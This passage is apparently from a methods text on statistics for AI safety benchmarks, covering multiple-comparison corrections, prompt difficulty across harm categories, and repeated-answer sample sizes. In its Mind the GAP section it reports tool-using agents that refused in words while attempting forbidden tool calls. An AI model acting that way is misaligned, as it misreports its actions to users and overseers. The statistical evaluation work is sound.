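Some evaluators instead use Nemenyi's test, which compares average ranks after Friedman's test. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) found, in a comparison of seven classifiers on 54 data sets, that whether two classifiers differed significantly depended on which others were in the pool, even though their own accuracies stayed the same. In a safety benchmark, adding a privacy category could similarly change whether fraud and self-harm differ significantly. Wilcoxon's test uses only the scores for the two categories being compared,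 so other categories affect the result only through the correction for the number of tests.

### Models, prompts or both

The margins calculated from Contreras's data apply only to whether the domains would still differ if someone gave these 226 prompts to another 20 models of the same kind. Each model contributes one score per domain, so the sample size is 20.

More prompts would make each score more precise, but even unlimited prompts would reduce the repeated-measures margin only from 13 points to about 10, because the models' true strengths differ. Doubling the number of models to 40 would instead reduce it to about 9. Detecting a true gap of 10 points between two domains with 80% power would take about 53 models.

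Twenty may also overstate the number of independent observations, since the models come from only ten providers. The two Claude models averaged 86.2% and 86.0%, and the two Mistral models averaged 70.3% and 69.7%. If models from the same provider always behaved alike, there would be only ten independent observations.

Suppose instead that a developer wants to know how these 20 models would do on new prompts. The sample is then the 20 to 25 prompts in each domain, and each observation is a prompt's average score over the models, which is how Wang and colleagues analysed their five questions per category. The spread between models is a poor measure of the error due to the choice of prompts, because unusually hard prompts lower all 20 scores together.

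Contreras kept the prompts private so that developers could not train on them. Scores for individual prompts were not published either, so the size of this error is unknown, but we can put limits on it. In a typical domain, the prompts' averages would have a standard deviation of about 8 points even if all the prompts were equally hard. In the privacy domain, the standard deviation could be as high as 43 points if all models gave the same verdict on each prompt. We assume 30 points in the next table.

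| The claim covers | Sample | Approximate margin for a pair of domains | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, same prompts | 20 models | 13 points | More models |
| Same models, other prompts | 20 to 25 prompts per domain | 29 points | More prompts |
| Other models and other prompts | Both | 30 points | Mainly more prompts |

With a margin of 29 or 30 points, only about 15 of the 45 pairs would still differ. Privacy would remain clearly below every domain except professional advice, where the result would be borderline. Contreras describes privacy as an industry-wide weakness. That claim covers other models and prompts, so the last row applies to it.

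*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight named models. Its analysis treats the models as fixed and allows for random differences between prompts and between the people who rated the answers. This suits a narrower claim about those eight models on similar prompts. A mixed-effects analysis of this kind can also treat the models as a sample from a larger group, if there are enough of them.

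### Are the categories comparable at all?

All these margins account only for chance. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that current benchmarks have no principled way to make prompts equally difficult across risk areas, so one category's prompts may be much harder than another's.

The prompt generator's settings differed across the ten domains. Contreras gave it hand-written examples for sexual content, hate speech and copyright, and used the default settings for the other seven. For sexual content, the generator also received extra instructions to produce realistic requests that probe the limits of the policy. Sexual content has one of the lowest scores, which would fit with harder prompts, but hate speech has one of the highest despite the examples. The settings alone do not explain the ranking, and the study did not measure how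 much they contributed.

The policies also differ in how easy they are to break. In the professional advice domain, models were asked how to win a court case without a lawyer. Llama 4 Scout gave general advice, added that it was not a lawyer, and passed. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave similar advice and recommended consulting an attorney, but failed. In the privacy domain, a request for song lyrics presented as from Adele's next album counts as impersonation. Contreras acknowledges that developers may see such requests as creative or satirical. If so, the low score partly reflects disagreement about what the rule should be.

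Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme case in an earlier benchmark, whose ten prompts on political activities had produced some of its highest attack success rates. Under the OpenAI policy in force at the time, answering would clearly have been a violation for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails.

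The wording of the grading instructions can change the gap between categories even when the answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, graded six models' answers to 400 HarmBench prompts with 12 versions of the instructions, all built on the same definition of harm. The rate of harmful answers varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, 3.5 for cybercrime and not at all for harassment. Averaged over the 12 versions, the rate was 17.5% for copyright and 15.0% for cybercrime, a gap of 2.5 points. Under the strictest version, the copyright rate must have been more than 20 points higher than the cybercrime rate. An evaluator using only one version could not see how much the gap depends on the wording.

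### Matching, modelling and narrower claims

One way to address this is to match the prompts, as with the two versions of one patient's story in the previous section. Filling one template with a different harm for each category keeps length, directness and pretext constant, but the harms may still differ in seriousness. For *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of how models trade safety against practical goals, people rated how harmful the supposedly harmful choices were, from 1 (much more harmful than the alternative) to 4 (no difference). The averages ranged from 2.12 for small injuries to 3.75, almost neutral, for loneliness or isolation. The main tests therefore used only scenarios that people clearly saw as harmful.

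*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* comes closer to matching than most studies because its annotators labelled prompts and answers in all four categories on one severity scale. Answers were harmful for 24.9% of the harmful sexual prompts, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% in the other categories. Sexual content also had the highest rate in a second test on public prompts, graded by a language model. The common scale makes unequal severity a less likely explanation for the gap, but it does not rule out unequal difficulty, because two prompts of medium severity can differ in how well they disguise their purpose.

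Another reply is to estimate difficulty statistically. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, gives the probability of a safe answer as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's level of safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this formula to six safety benchmarks and could predict each prompt's rate of safe answers closely.

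This works well for comparing models, but it cannot separate difficult prompts from weak safeguards when comparing categories. If each model has a single θ for all categories, any overall gap between categories counts as difficulty by definition. If each model has a separate θ per category, adding the same amount to every θ and every b in the privacy category leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data then fit hard prompts with good safeguards as well as they fit easy prompts with poor safeguards. Exam designers solve this by putting some of the same questions in both tests, but a privacy prompt cannot also be a self-harm prompt. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the difficulty values depend on the models tested.

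The assumption of a single θ is also doubtful. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities and three factors explained 77%.

Difficulty models can still show whether a model is weak in a category relative to other models. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 45.5% on privacy, its worst domain, but no other model did better and the average was 24.3%. Comparing its privacy score with other models' is fairer than comparing it with its own scores in other domains, because every model answered the same privacy prompts.

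The simplest reply is to limit the claim. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports failure rates by medical specialty but describes them as concentrations of risk in its own data set, not as estimates adjusted for difficulty. Contreras could similarly claim only that, on these prompts, these 20 models broke Aymara's privacy policy more often than its other nine policies. That would help someone decide which failures to examine first.

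Chouldechova and colleagues accept a broader claim comparing categories when each set of prompts represents the harmful requests that users actually send in that category. If users' privacy requests are harder to refuse than their hate speech requests, that difference is part of what the developer wants to measure. The result describes how often the system misbehaves in use, but it doesn't show that the system is inherently more vulnerable to one risk than another.

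### Why more prompts do not remove the bias

The observed gap between two categories has four parts:

observed gap = difference in safeguards + difference in prompt difficulty + difference in grading strictness + sampling error

A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Suppose that a model's safeguards are equally good in two categories, but harder prompts in one of them lower its true score there from 75% to 65%. With 25 prompts per category, a test of two proportions has a 12% chance of finding a significant difference. The chance rises to 69% with 250 prompts and over 99% with 1,000. A significant result is correct, because the true scores differ. But an evaluator who takes it to mean that the safeguards differ is more likely to make that mistake with a larger sample.

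Varying how the prompts are made can help with error that more prompts from the same source cannot reduce. If several teams independently write prompts for every category, the evaluator can see how much the gap between categories changes from one team's set to the next. The sample size for measuring that change is the number of teams, so five teams with 50 prompts each would reveal more about this error than one team with 250. Any habit that all the teams share, such as writing more direct requests about weapons than about privacy, would still bias the result.

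## Mind the GAP: eighteen planned comparisons and the correction for many tests

Tukey's method suits a study that compares every pair of averages. Many safety evaluations make a less regular set of comparisons and need a correction that works for any set of tests. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) applied the Bonferroni rule to 18 planned comparisons and left their breakdowns by domain uncorrected.

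Mind the GAP tested six language models as agents that could call tools, for example to query patient records or read passwords. An answer counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call, whatever it wrote to the user. The researchers compared three versions of the models' instructions. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one urged it to call its tools first and answer later. Even with the safety reminder, models refused in words but made the forbidden call in 219 cases.

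| Model | Safe, neutral | Safe, with safety reminder | Safe, with tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Comparing the three versions in pairs for each of the six models gives 18 comparisons. All 18 differences were significant at 0.05 in two-proportion tests, and 16 remained significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/18, or 0.0028. The two that did not were the drops from neutral to tool-encouraging instructions for Claude (p = 0.007) and Kimi (p = 0.017).

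A small p-value does not show why two rates differ. DeepSeek's safe rate, for example, rose when the instructions encouraged tool use, mainly because the share of its conversations with no tool calls rose from 7% to 35%.

### Which sample the power figure describes

Cartagena and Teixeira report about 252 answers per model and condition, with a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 percentage points at 80% power. They state this just after introducing the corrected threshold, but a footnote shows that the calculation uses an α of 0.05 and a baseline of 30%. The figure is right for those inputs, since the formula gives about 12 points from a baseline of 30% or 50%. With the corrected α of 0.0028, the minimum detectable effect at the same power is about 17 points.

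However, the 18 tests used more data than that. Each model answered 42 scenarios in two wordings, three times each, under three kinds of monitoring, which makes 756 answers per condition, while the figure of 252 covers only one kind of monitoring. The published p-values are also consistent with 756 answers. With 252, Claude's six-point drop would have a p-value of 0.11 instead of 0.007, and only 13 of the 18 comparisons would pass the corrected threshold. If all 756 answers were independent, the corrected tests could detect a difference of 9 or 10 points.

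The published figure of 10 to 13 points does describe another comparison in the study, between about 252 answers with software that blocks forbidden calls and 252 without it. The researchers wanted to know whether blocking makes a model attempt fewer forbidden calls. They found no significant difference for any model (all p-values were above 0.27), and they rightly add that this does not rule out a smaller deterrent effect.

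Nine answers to the same prompt are not independent observations, and Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their tests don't account for this. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration and repeated the selection 100 times. Of the 16 surviving differences, the three smallest lost significance. The other 13 remained significant, including the effect of the safety reminder on all six models.

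Mind the GAP gives the sample for this check as about 84 answers per cell. At that size, DeepSeek's rise from 21% to 38% would have a p-value of about 0.016 and GPT-5.2's fall from 31% to 16% a p-value of about 0.022, so neither would meet the corrected threshold of 0.0028. The published rates imply thirteen significant comparisons for 84 answers at the uncorrected threshold of 0.05, or for 252 answers at the corrected one. The large effects of the safety reminder on GPT-5.2, Kimi and GLM are significant on either reading.

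### Holm's method

Bonferroni holds every test to the same strict threshold, α/m, where m is the number of tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that only the smallest p-value needs to meet it. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m. If it passes, the evaluator compares the second with α/(m − 1), then the third with α/(m − 2), and so on until one fails. That test and all later ones count as not significant.

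In *Mind the GAP*, 16 p-values are below 0.0028, so they pass their own steps as well. Two tests are then left. Claude's 0.007 has to beat 0.05/2, or 0.025, and does. Kimi's 0.017 has to beat 0.05 and does. With Holm's method all 18 differences are significant, and the guarantee against false alarms is the same as Bonferroni's. (Both p-values still treat repeated answers as independent, so these two small differences remain the least secure.)

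The guarantee still holds with the looser thresholds. Suppose that k of the m comparisons have no true difference, and consider the first of these that the method wrongly declares significant. Every earlier rejection was correct, so there were at most m − k of them, and at least k tests remained. The threshold at that step was therefore at most α/k. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the k tests with no true difference has a p-value that low is at most α.

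Holm gives an example with ten tests in which four true effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's method detects both 57% of the time. Holm concluded that his method should replace Bonferroni wherever people use it, since it never rejects fewer false hypotheses. Its one limitation for safety reports is that it does not give narrower confidence intervals. An evaluator who publishes intervals for all 18 gaps, with 95% confidence that they all contain the true gap, still needs Bonferroni's wider intervals.

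### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the more lenient goal of limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a study declares significant. With a 5% limit, a study that reports 20 differences could expect about one of them to be false.

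Their method also starts by sorting the p-values. The evaluator finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most i·α/m, then declares that test and every test ranked before it significant.

Suppose a developer compares a new model with the old one in ten categories and gets these invented p-values:

| Category | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
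| Self-harm | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Privacy | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Weapons | 0.013 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Harassment | 0.029 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Malware | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Misinformation | 0.210 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| Sexual content | 0.450 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| Copyright | 0.800 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Seven categories have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for every category, and only fraud and self-harm meet it. Under Holm's method, privacy is also significant, but the procedure stops at weapons, so no later category counts as significant even if its p-value is below its own threshold.

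Benjamini-Hochberg starts from the largest p-value instead. Harassment is the first category to meet its threshold (0.029 against 0.030), so it and the five categories with smaller p-values are significant. That includes hate speech, even though it misses its own threshold of 0.025. Of the seven, only malware is no longer significant.

The choice depends on what the developer will do with the list. Someone deciding which categories to investigate can tolerate an occasional false entry, so they can use the six that Benjamini-Hochberg identifies. Holm's method is safer for a public statement that the new model is worse on hate speech, because that claim has to be reliable on its own. The false discovery rate is an average over many studies, so it does not mean that any one of the six is 95% certain.

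Benjamini-Hochberg also requires tests that are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons between pairs of categories share data and may not qualify. A version that works under any dependence divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. Only fraud would then remain significant in this list, fewer results than with Bonferroni.

### A HarmBench table without correction

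*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) includes several tables of tests by harm category, most of them marked as uncorrected. The researchers trained one version of a language model on principles drawn from virtue ethics and another on principles of obedience to human authority. A third version was trained only to be helpful. For the large Mistral model, they compared the three versions on 300 HarmBench prompts in six categories. Comparing each pair of versions in each category again makes 18 tests, with the same Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028.

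Nine of the 18 comparisons have p-values below 0.05. If no version truly differed from another, we would expect about one. The rates below are shares of harmful requests fulfilled. The p-values for misinformation and for virtuous versus obedient come from the published counts.

| Category | Comparison | Rates | p-value | Passes Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Helpful, virtuous | 43.3%, 13.4% | 0.0001 | Yes |
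| Chemical and biological | Helpful, virtuous | 26.8%, 3.6% | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Chemical and biological | Helpful, obedient | 26.8%, 3.6% | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Misinformation | Helpful, virtuous | 72.3%, 44.6% | 0.0014 | Yes |
| Misinformation | Helpful, obedient | 72.3%, 44.6% | 0.0014 | Yes |
| Cybercrime | Virtuous, obedient | 13.4%, 35.8% | 0.0026 | Yes |
| Illegal activities | Helpful, virtuous | 12.3%, 1.5% | 0.033 | No |
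| General harm | Helpful, virtuous | 22.7%, 0% | 0.048 | No |
| General harm | Helpful, obedient | 22.7%, 0% | 0.048 | No |

Six results remain significant after correction, and Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg give the same six. The last, on cybercrime, is the most interesting because the study argues that an obedient model is easier to misuse than a virtuous one, and this is the only category in the table where the two differ significantly. The paper prints the p-value as 0.003, which seems to miss the threshold, but the counts (9 and 24 of 67 prompts) give 0.0026, which meets it.

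That result also depends on the version of the chi-square test. For their smaller Mistral models, Del Pinal and colleagues used a continuity correction, which makes the test stricter to account for counts being whole numbers. Here it would raise the p-value to 0.005, and the difference would not be significant under either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

Bonferroni and Holm rarely disagree on real data, but they do for the smaller models. The obedient version fulfilled 23 of 54 misinformation requests, and a version trained on general principles fulfilled 8. The p-value for this difference is 0.0029, which misses Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0028 but passes Holm's second step, at 0.05/17. Without the continuity correction, it would be 0.0014 and pass both. The difference between the obedient version and the virtuous one, which fulfilled 3 of 54, passes under any of these methods. On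 a third base model, Qwen3.5, none of the 18 category tests reached 0.05 even before correction for multiple tests.

### What Bonferroni costs in sample size

Compared with a single test at 0.05 and 80% power, a corrected test needs a sample larger by a factor of

(z′ + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)²

where z′ is the value that matches the corrected α. The next table applies this to a small effect (h = 0.2). Ten categories have 45 pairs, and SORRY-Bench's 44 categories have 946.

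| Tests in the family | Corrected α | Prompts per group | Multiple of one test | Power with only 393 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 393 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 18 | 0.0028 | 735 | 1.9 | 42% |
| 45 | 0.0011 | 842 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 946 | 0.00005 | 1,193 | 3.0 | 11% |

The required sample size grows slowly once the family of tests is large. Doubling the number of tests from 946 adds only about 7% to the sample, because the tail of the normal distribution falls so quickly that a small increase in z′ halves the chance of a false alarm in each test.

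Planning for one test and correcting afterwards does far more damage, as the last column shows. With 18 tests, the evaluator would then miss a true small effect more than half the time. Holm's method recovers some of the lost power, but the amount depends on how many other differences turn out to be large, which nobody knows in advance, so it is prudent to plan with the Bonferroni threshold and analyse with Holm's method.

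### Which tests belong together

All three methods depend on the number of tests, so the evaluator has to decide which tests to count. Contreras's study has ten categories and 20 models. Comparing every pair of category averages takes 45 tests, comparing every pair of categories within each model takes 900, and comparing every pair of models in every category takes 1,900.

A workable rule is to group tests that could each lead to the same claim or decision. If a developer will delay a release over a rise in any of ten categories, the ten tests form one family because a false alarm in any of them could cause a needless delay. If separate teams maintain the fraud and self-harm filters and act independently, each can reasonably correct for only its own tests, although the company as a whole will see more false alarms.

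Cartagena and Teixeira's family of 18 tests covers every model, which fits a general claim that instructions change how agents behave. Someone who uses only Claude could count three tests, and Claude's p-value of 0.007 would then pass even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017. Adding the study's two other measures of failure (refusing in words while acting, and leaking personal data) would expand the full family to 54 tests, and the 16 differences would still pass.

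The choice of family matters a great deal for the study's breakdown by domain. With neutral instructions, Kimi's safe rate was 21% in finance and 7% in devops, the running of a company's computer systems. A two-proportion test on about 126 answers per domain gives a p-value of about 0.001. Six domains form 15 pairs, so the threshold within one model is 0.0033 and the difference is significant. Across all six models there are 90 pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.0006, and the difference is no longer significant. An evaluator who chooses the family after seeing the p-value can therefore decide whether the difference counts as significant.

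Even an honest evaluator faces this problem. Someone who notices Kimi's gap because it is large has, in effect, looked through all 90 pairs, whether or not they ran 90 tests. Counting only the tests in the final paper would understate how many pairs they compared.

The remedy is to write down the comparisons, the family of tests and the correction before collecting data. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a study of whether language models can stand in for human survey respondents, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) fixed their comparisons and correction before the first call to a model, put the locked plan in their public repository, and named the two analyses they added later. Readers can then tell which p-values come from tests the researchers chose before seeing any results.

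A plan also lets a team run fewer tests. MPOG (2025), a research group that studies surgery and anaesthesia, advises researchers with several outcomes to consider choosing a primary outcome or a global measure instead of adjusting p-values. It mentions Benjamini-Hochberg for cases where they still need to adjust. A safety team could similarly name the two or three categories that its release decision will depend on, test those with full power, and treat the rest as exploratory.

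### What exploratory results can support

Cartagena and Teixeira label their results by domain and by prompt wording as exploratory and leave the p-values uncorrected. This is reasonable as long as readers treat the results as leads for further testing.

For example, only GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference between requests that named a tool and requests that described the goal (p = 0.018). With six models, the chance of at least one p-value that low is about 10% even if wording never matters. The result is worth a second study, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from the others.

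The domain results are stronger in one respect, because the models partly agree. All six had their two highest safe rates in the employment and legal scenarios. Cartagena and Teixeira write that no model reverses the ranking of domains, but in their table the hardest domain was education for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and devops for the other four. Each domain has only seven scenarios in two wordings, so part of its difficulty may come from those particular scenarios.

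*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), another test of agents, has 30 categories and therefore 435 possible pairs. It presents its category results as observed patterns and gives the exact counts, without claiming a precise ranking. No correction is necessary because it doesn't call any difference significant.

### The case against correcting

Some epidemiologists reject corrections altogether. Kenneth Rothman made the best-known argument for this in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Corrections that prevent false alarms also hide some true effects. He argued that routine correction makes sense only if chance is the first explanation for everything researchers observe, an assumption he called the "universal null hypothesis". In his view, scientists who study real regularities should accept some wrong leads to avoid missing important ones. According to *Dealing with multiple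 testing* (2020), this is the clearest statement of the objection, and it carried weight because Rothman was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology* and wrote a widely used textbook.

In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), Thomas Perneger added the practical complaint that the correction makes the meaning of one result depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. A rise in self-harm failures with p = 0.01 would be significant in a study of three categories but not in a study of thirty, even with identical self-harm data. Perneger recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why. In *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* (1998), Savitz and Olshan go further and would seldom use hypothesis tests at all.

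Andrew Frane answers part of this. Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when some differences are real, so the method does not assume that every difference is zero. It also allows a separate conclusion about each test. Perneger had compared the method to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and tells the patient only that some are abnormal. Frane points out that this comparison describes a single overall test, such as a chi-square test of all categories at once, rather than Bonferroni.

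Rothman's premise fits some safety comparisons better than others. Two harm categories almost never have exactly equal failure rates, so a false alarm in the strict sense is rare there. The practical danger is getting the direction wrong or exaggerating the gap, and picking the most striking of many results makes both errors more likely. In other comparisons, the true difference can be zero. For example, Cartagena and Teixeira's silent monitoring changed nothing the model received, so any apparent effect would have been noise.

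Perneger's complaint is harder to dismiss, because the evidence about self-harm does not change when someone adds 27 categories to the study. But the added categories do change how the result reaches the reader. The largest of thirty gaps, unlike an average one, has been selected for its size. A result named in advance has not been selected this way, which is another reason to keep the list of primary comparisons short.

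### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

The objection that the correction causes researchers to miss true effects is serious in safety work, where a missed danger can do far more damage than a false alarm. If the sample size was planned for one test and 18 are run, Bonferroni raises the chance of missing a true effect of the planned size from 20% to 58%.

Instead of dropping the correction, an evaluator can decide in advance to accept a 20% chance of any false alarm across the 18 comparisons, rather than 5%, which raises the power from 42% to 60%. Retesting is usually better. Suppose the evaluator screens all 18 categories at an uncorrected 0.05, then retests only the flagged ones at 0.05 on new prompts. A category with no true difference passes both tests at most 0.25% of the time, so the chance of any false alarm across all 18 stays below 5%. If each test has 80% power,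 a true difference passes both 64% of the time.

The first round can also lead to precautions, such as holding back a feature, before the second round settles whether the difference is real. The second round must use new prompts, because rerunning the old ones would repeat any peculiarity in them that produced the first result.

Correction can work against safety when a developer wants to show that nothing got worse. A stricter threshold produces fewer significant differences, so Bonferroni correction makes it easier to report "no significant increase in any category". The right procedure is a one-sided equivalence test for each category, because only an increase matters.

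If the claim is that all ten categories pass, the ten tests need no correction, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim, but they do need larger samples. With 80% power in each of ten independent tests, a model that is no worse in any category would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 98% power in each category, which requires roughly 2.2 times as many prompts.

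## Thirty suicide questions asked a hundred times: repeats and effective sample size

An evaluator who needs more data can write new prompts or repeat the old ones. Repeating them takes much less work and can turn 30 questions into thousands of answers. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used repeats to compare Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, with three of OpenAI's general-purpose models. The paper discloses that four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

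Clinicians had graded the 30 suicide questions by risk. The lowest-risk questions ask about statistics or policy, and the highest-risk ones ask about methods. Each of the four models answered every question 100 times, which gave 12,000 answers. GPT-4o marked an answer as direct if it gave the information requested. The questions and the 100-repeat design come from McBain and colleagues' earlier study of three other chatbots. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, calls that study's evidence the most methodologically robust so far and mentions its 9,000 answers.

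| Risk grade | Questions | Ash, direct answers | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 0.2% | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| High | 5 | 0% | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Medium | 10 | 18.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| Low | 5 | 26.6% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Very low | 4 | 5.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with each GPT model within each grade, using a chi-square test or, where expected counts were small, Fisher's exact test. In the four lower grades every difference had p < 0.001. In the highest grade only GPT-5.1 differed from Ash.

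A lower rate of direct answers is not always safer, because there is little reason to withhold a national statistic. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, said Ash adjusted its directness more appropriately as risk increased. The later revision drops that claim and warns that directness is not in itself a measure of safety, because a less direct answer may mean that Ash is avoiding the subject.

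### The same answers, counted by question

The chi-square tests treat each model's 1,000 answers to the ten medium-risk questions as independent. But GPT-5 answered two of the ten questions directly every time and never answered another two directly, so after a few answers to any of these four, the rest were predictable.

The paper's supplement gives the rate for every question, so a reader can redo the comparison using the difference between the two models' rates on each question. For GPT-5 and Ash on the medium-risk questions, the ten differences in percentage points are 0, 98, 57, 0, 100, −13, 10, 16, 90 and 78. Their mean is 43.6 and their standard deviation is 45.4, so the standard error is 45.4/√10, or 14.4 points. A paired t-test gives t = 3.04 and p = 0.014, whereas the published chi-square of 396 corresponds to a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁰.

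The next table does the same for other comparisons with Ash. It includes Gemini 3 Flash, one of three models that the revision added.

| Risk grade and model | Direct answers, Ash and other model | p-value over answers, as published | p-value over questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high, GPT-5.1 | 0.2%, 13.7% | < 0.001 | 0.36 |
| High, GPT-5 | 0%, 33.6% | < 0.001 | 0.08 |
| High, GPT-5.1 | 0%, 78.8% | < 0.001 | 0.007 |
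| Medium, GPT-5 | 18.3%, 61.9% | < 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Medium, Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3%, 12.8% | < 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Very low, GPT-5 | 5.25%, 100% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The first row depends almost entirely on one question, which GPT-5.1 answered directly 81 times out of 100. The Gemini result comes from two questions that ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and most people would want a direct answer to those. On the other eight questions, both models had rates of 0% or 1%. In the last row, four questions are enough because the gap was at least 91 percentage points on each.

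These t-tests are rough because they assume roughly normal differences, and several of the lists are mostly zeros. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, gives a p-value of 0.023 for GPT-5 on the medium-risk questions. The high-risk grade has only five questions, so this test can't give a p-value below 0.06 there, and no result could reach significance.

The broad finding holds up, because across all 30 questions GPT-5 was 43 points more direct than Ash, with a standard error of 7.6 points (p < 0.00001).

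The paper's main safety result is harder to check because the paper reports only the totals for each category. The result comes from a second set of prompts, ten each on self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, with each prompt again repeated 100 times. On self-harm, GPT-5 gave 120 harmful answers in 1,000 and Ash gave 4. The difference would be clearly significant if each prompt drew about 12 of GPT-5's 120, but a test over prompts would not be significant if two prompts drew all of them. The reported totals are consistent with either case.

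### Two kinds of variance

Miller's sample-size formula has one term for variation between questions and others for variation between repeated answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise and measures them separately. For a single model, with k questions and m answers to each, the variance of the average is

σ_B²/k + σ_W²/(k·m)

where σ_B² is the variance between questions and σ_W² the average variance within them. Repeats reduce only the second term, while new questions reduce both.

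GPT-5's medium-risk answers can serve as an example. The within-question variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the ten questions, about 0.083. The ten rates have a variance of 0.171, and subtracting the small part due to having only 100 answers per question leaves σ_B² = 0.170. These values give the following standard errors for GPT-5's rate:

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error, in points |
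|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 13.1 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

Fifteen questions asked once give as much precision as ten questions asked a hundred times. The last 90 repeats of each question reduced the standard error by only 0.3 points. For the comparison with Ash, ten questions whose differences vary this much give 80% power only if the true gap is about 45 points, and more repeats would hardly change that.

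### When to pay for repeats

All of this assumes a claim about medium-risk questions in general. If the claim concerns only these ten, σ_B² drops out, and the standard error of GPT-5's rate is √(0.083/1,000), or 0.9 points. The published chi-square tests are then valid and even a little conservative. This applies to a developer who reruns the same suite after every update to see whether the answers have changed. Wang's example is a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to get those questions right. Wang argues that most evaluations are meant to measure a more general ability, so their error bars have to include data noise.

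Repeats also help when a model's answers vary a lot and the questions differ little. This is more common in paired comparisons, which remove the variation in question difficulty that both models share. Wang measured noise from both sources for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for p < 0.05 if the analysis ignores pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4.

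Those are tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang does not know whether the pattern extends to other evaluations. It does not hold for Ash and GPT-5 on the medium-risk questions, where the differences vary more between questions (variance 0.205) than within them (0.099). One reason may be that Ash and GPT-5 follow different policies on whole types of question. The difference between two successive versions of one model would probably vary less from question to question, which would make repeats more useful.

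Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, does not solve the problem. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

A third use for repeats is finding rare answers. Ash gave a direct answer to one of the six highest-risk questions once in 100 attempts. A single run would almost certainly have missed that answer, but a deployed chatbot may get the same question thousands of times.

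If a new question costs c times as much as one more answer, the best number of answers per question for a fixed budget is

m = √(c·σ_W²/σ_B²)

For GPT-5's medium-risk rate, the ratio of within-question to between-question variance is 0.49. Even if writing and checking a new question costs as much as 100 answers, it is best to ask each question only seven times. Asking each question a hundred times would be best only if a new question cost about 20,000 times as much as an answer.

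### The design effect

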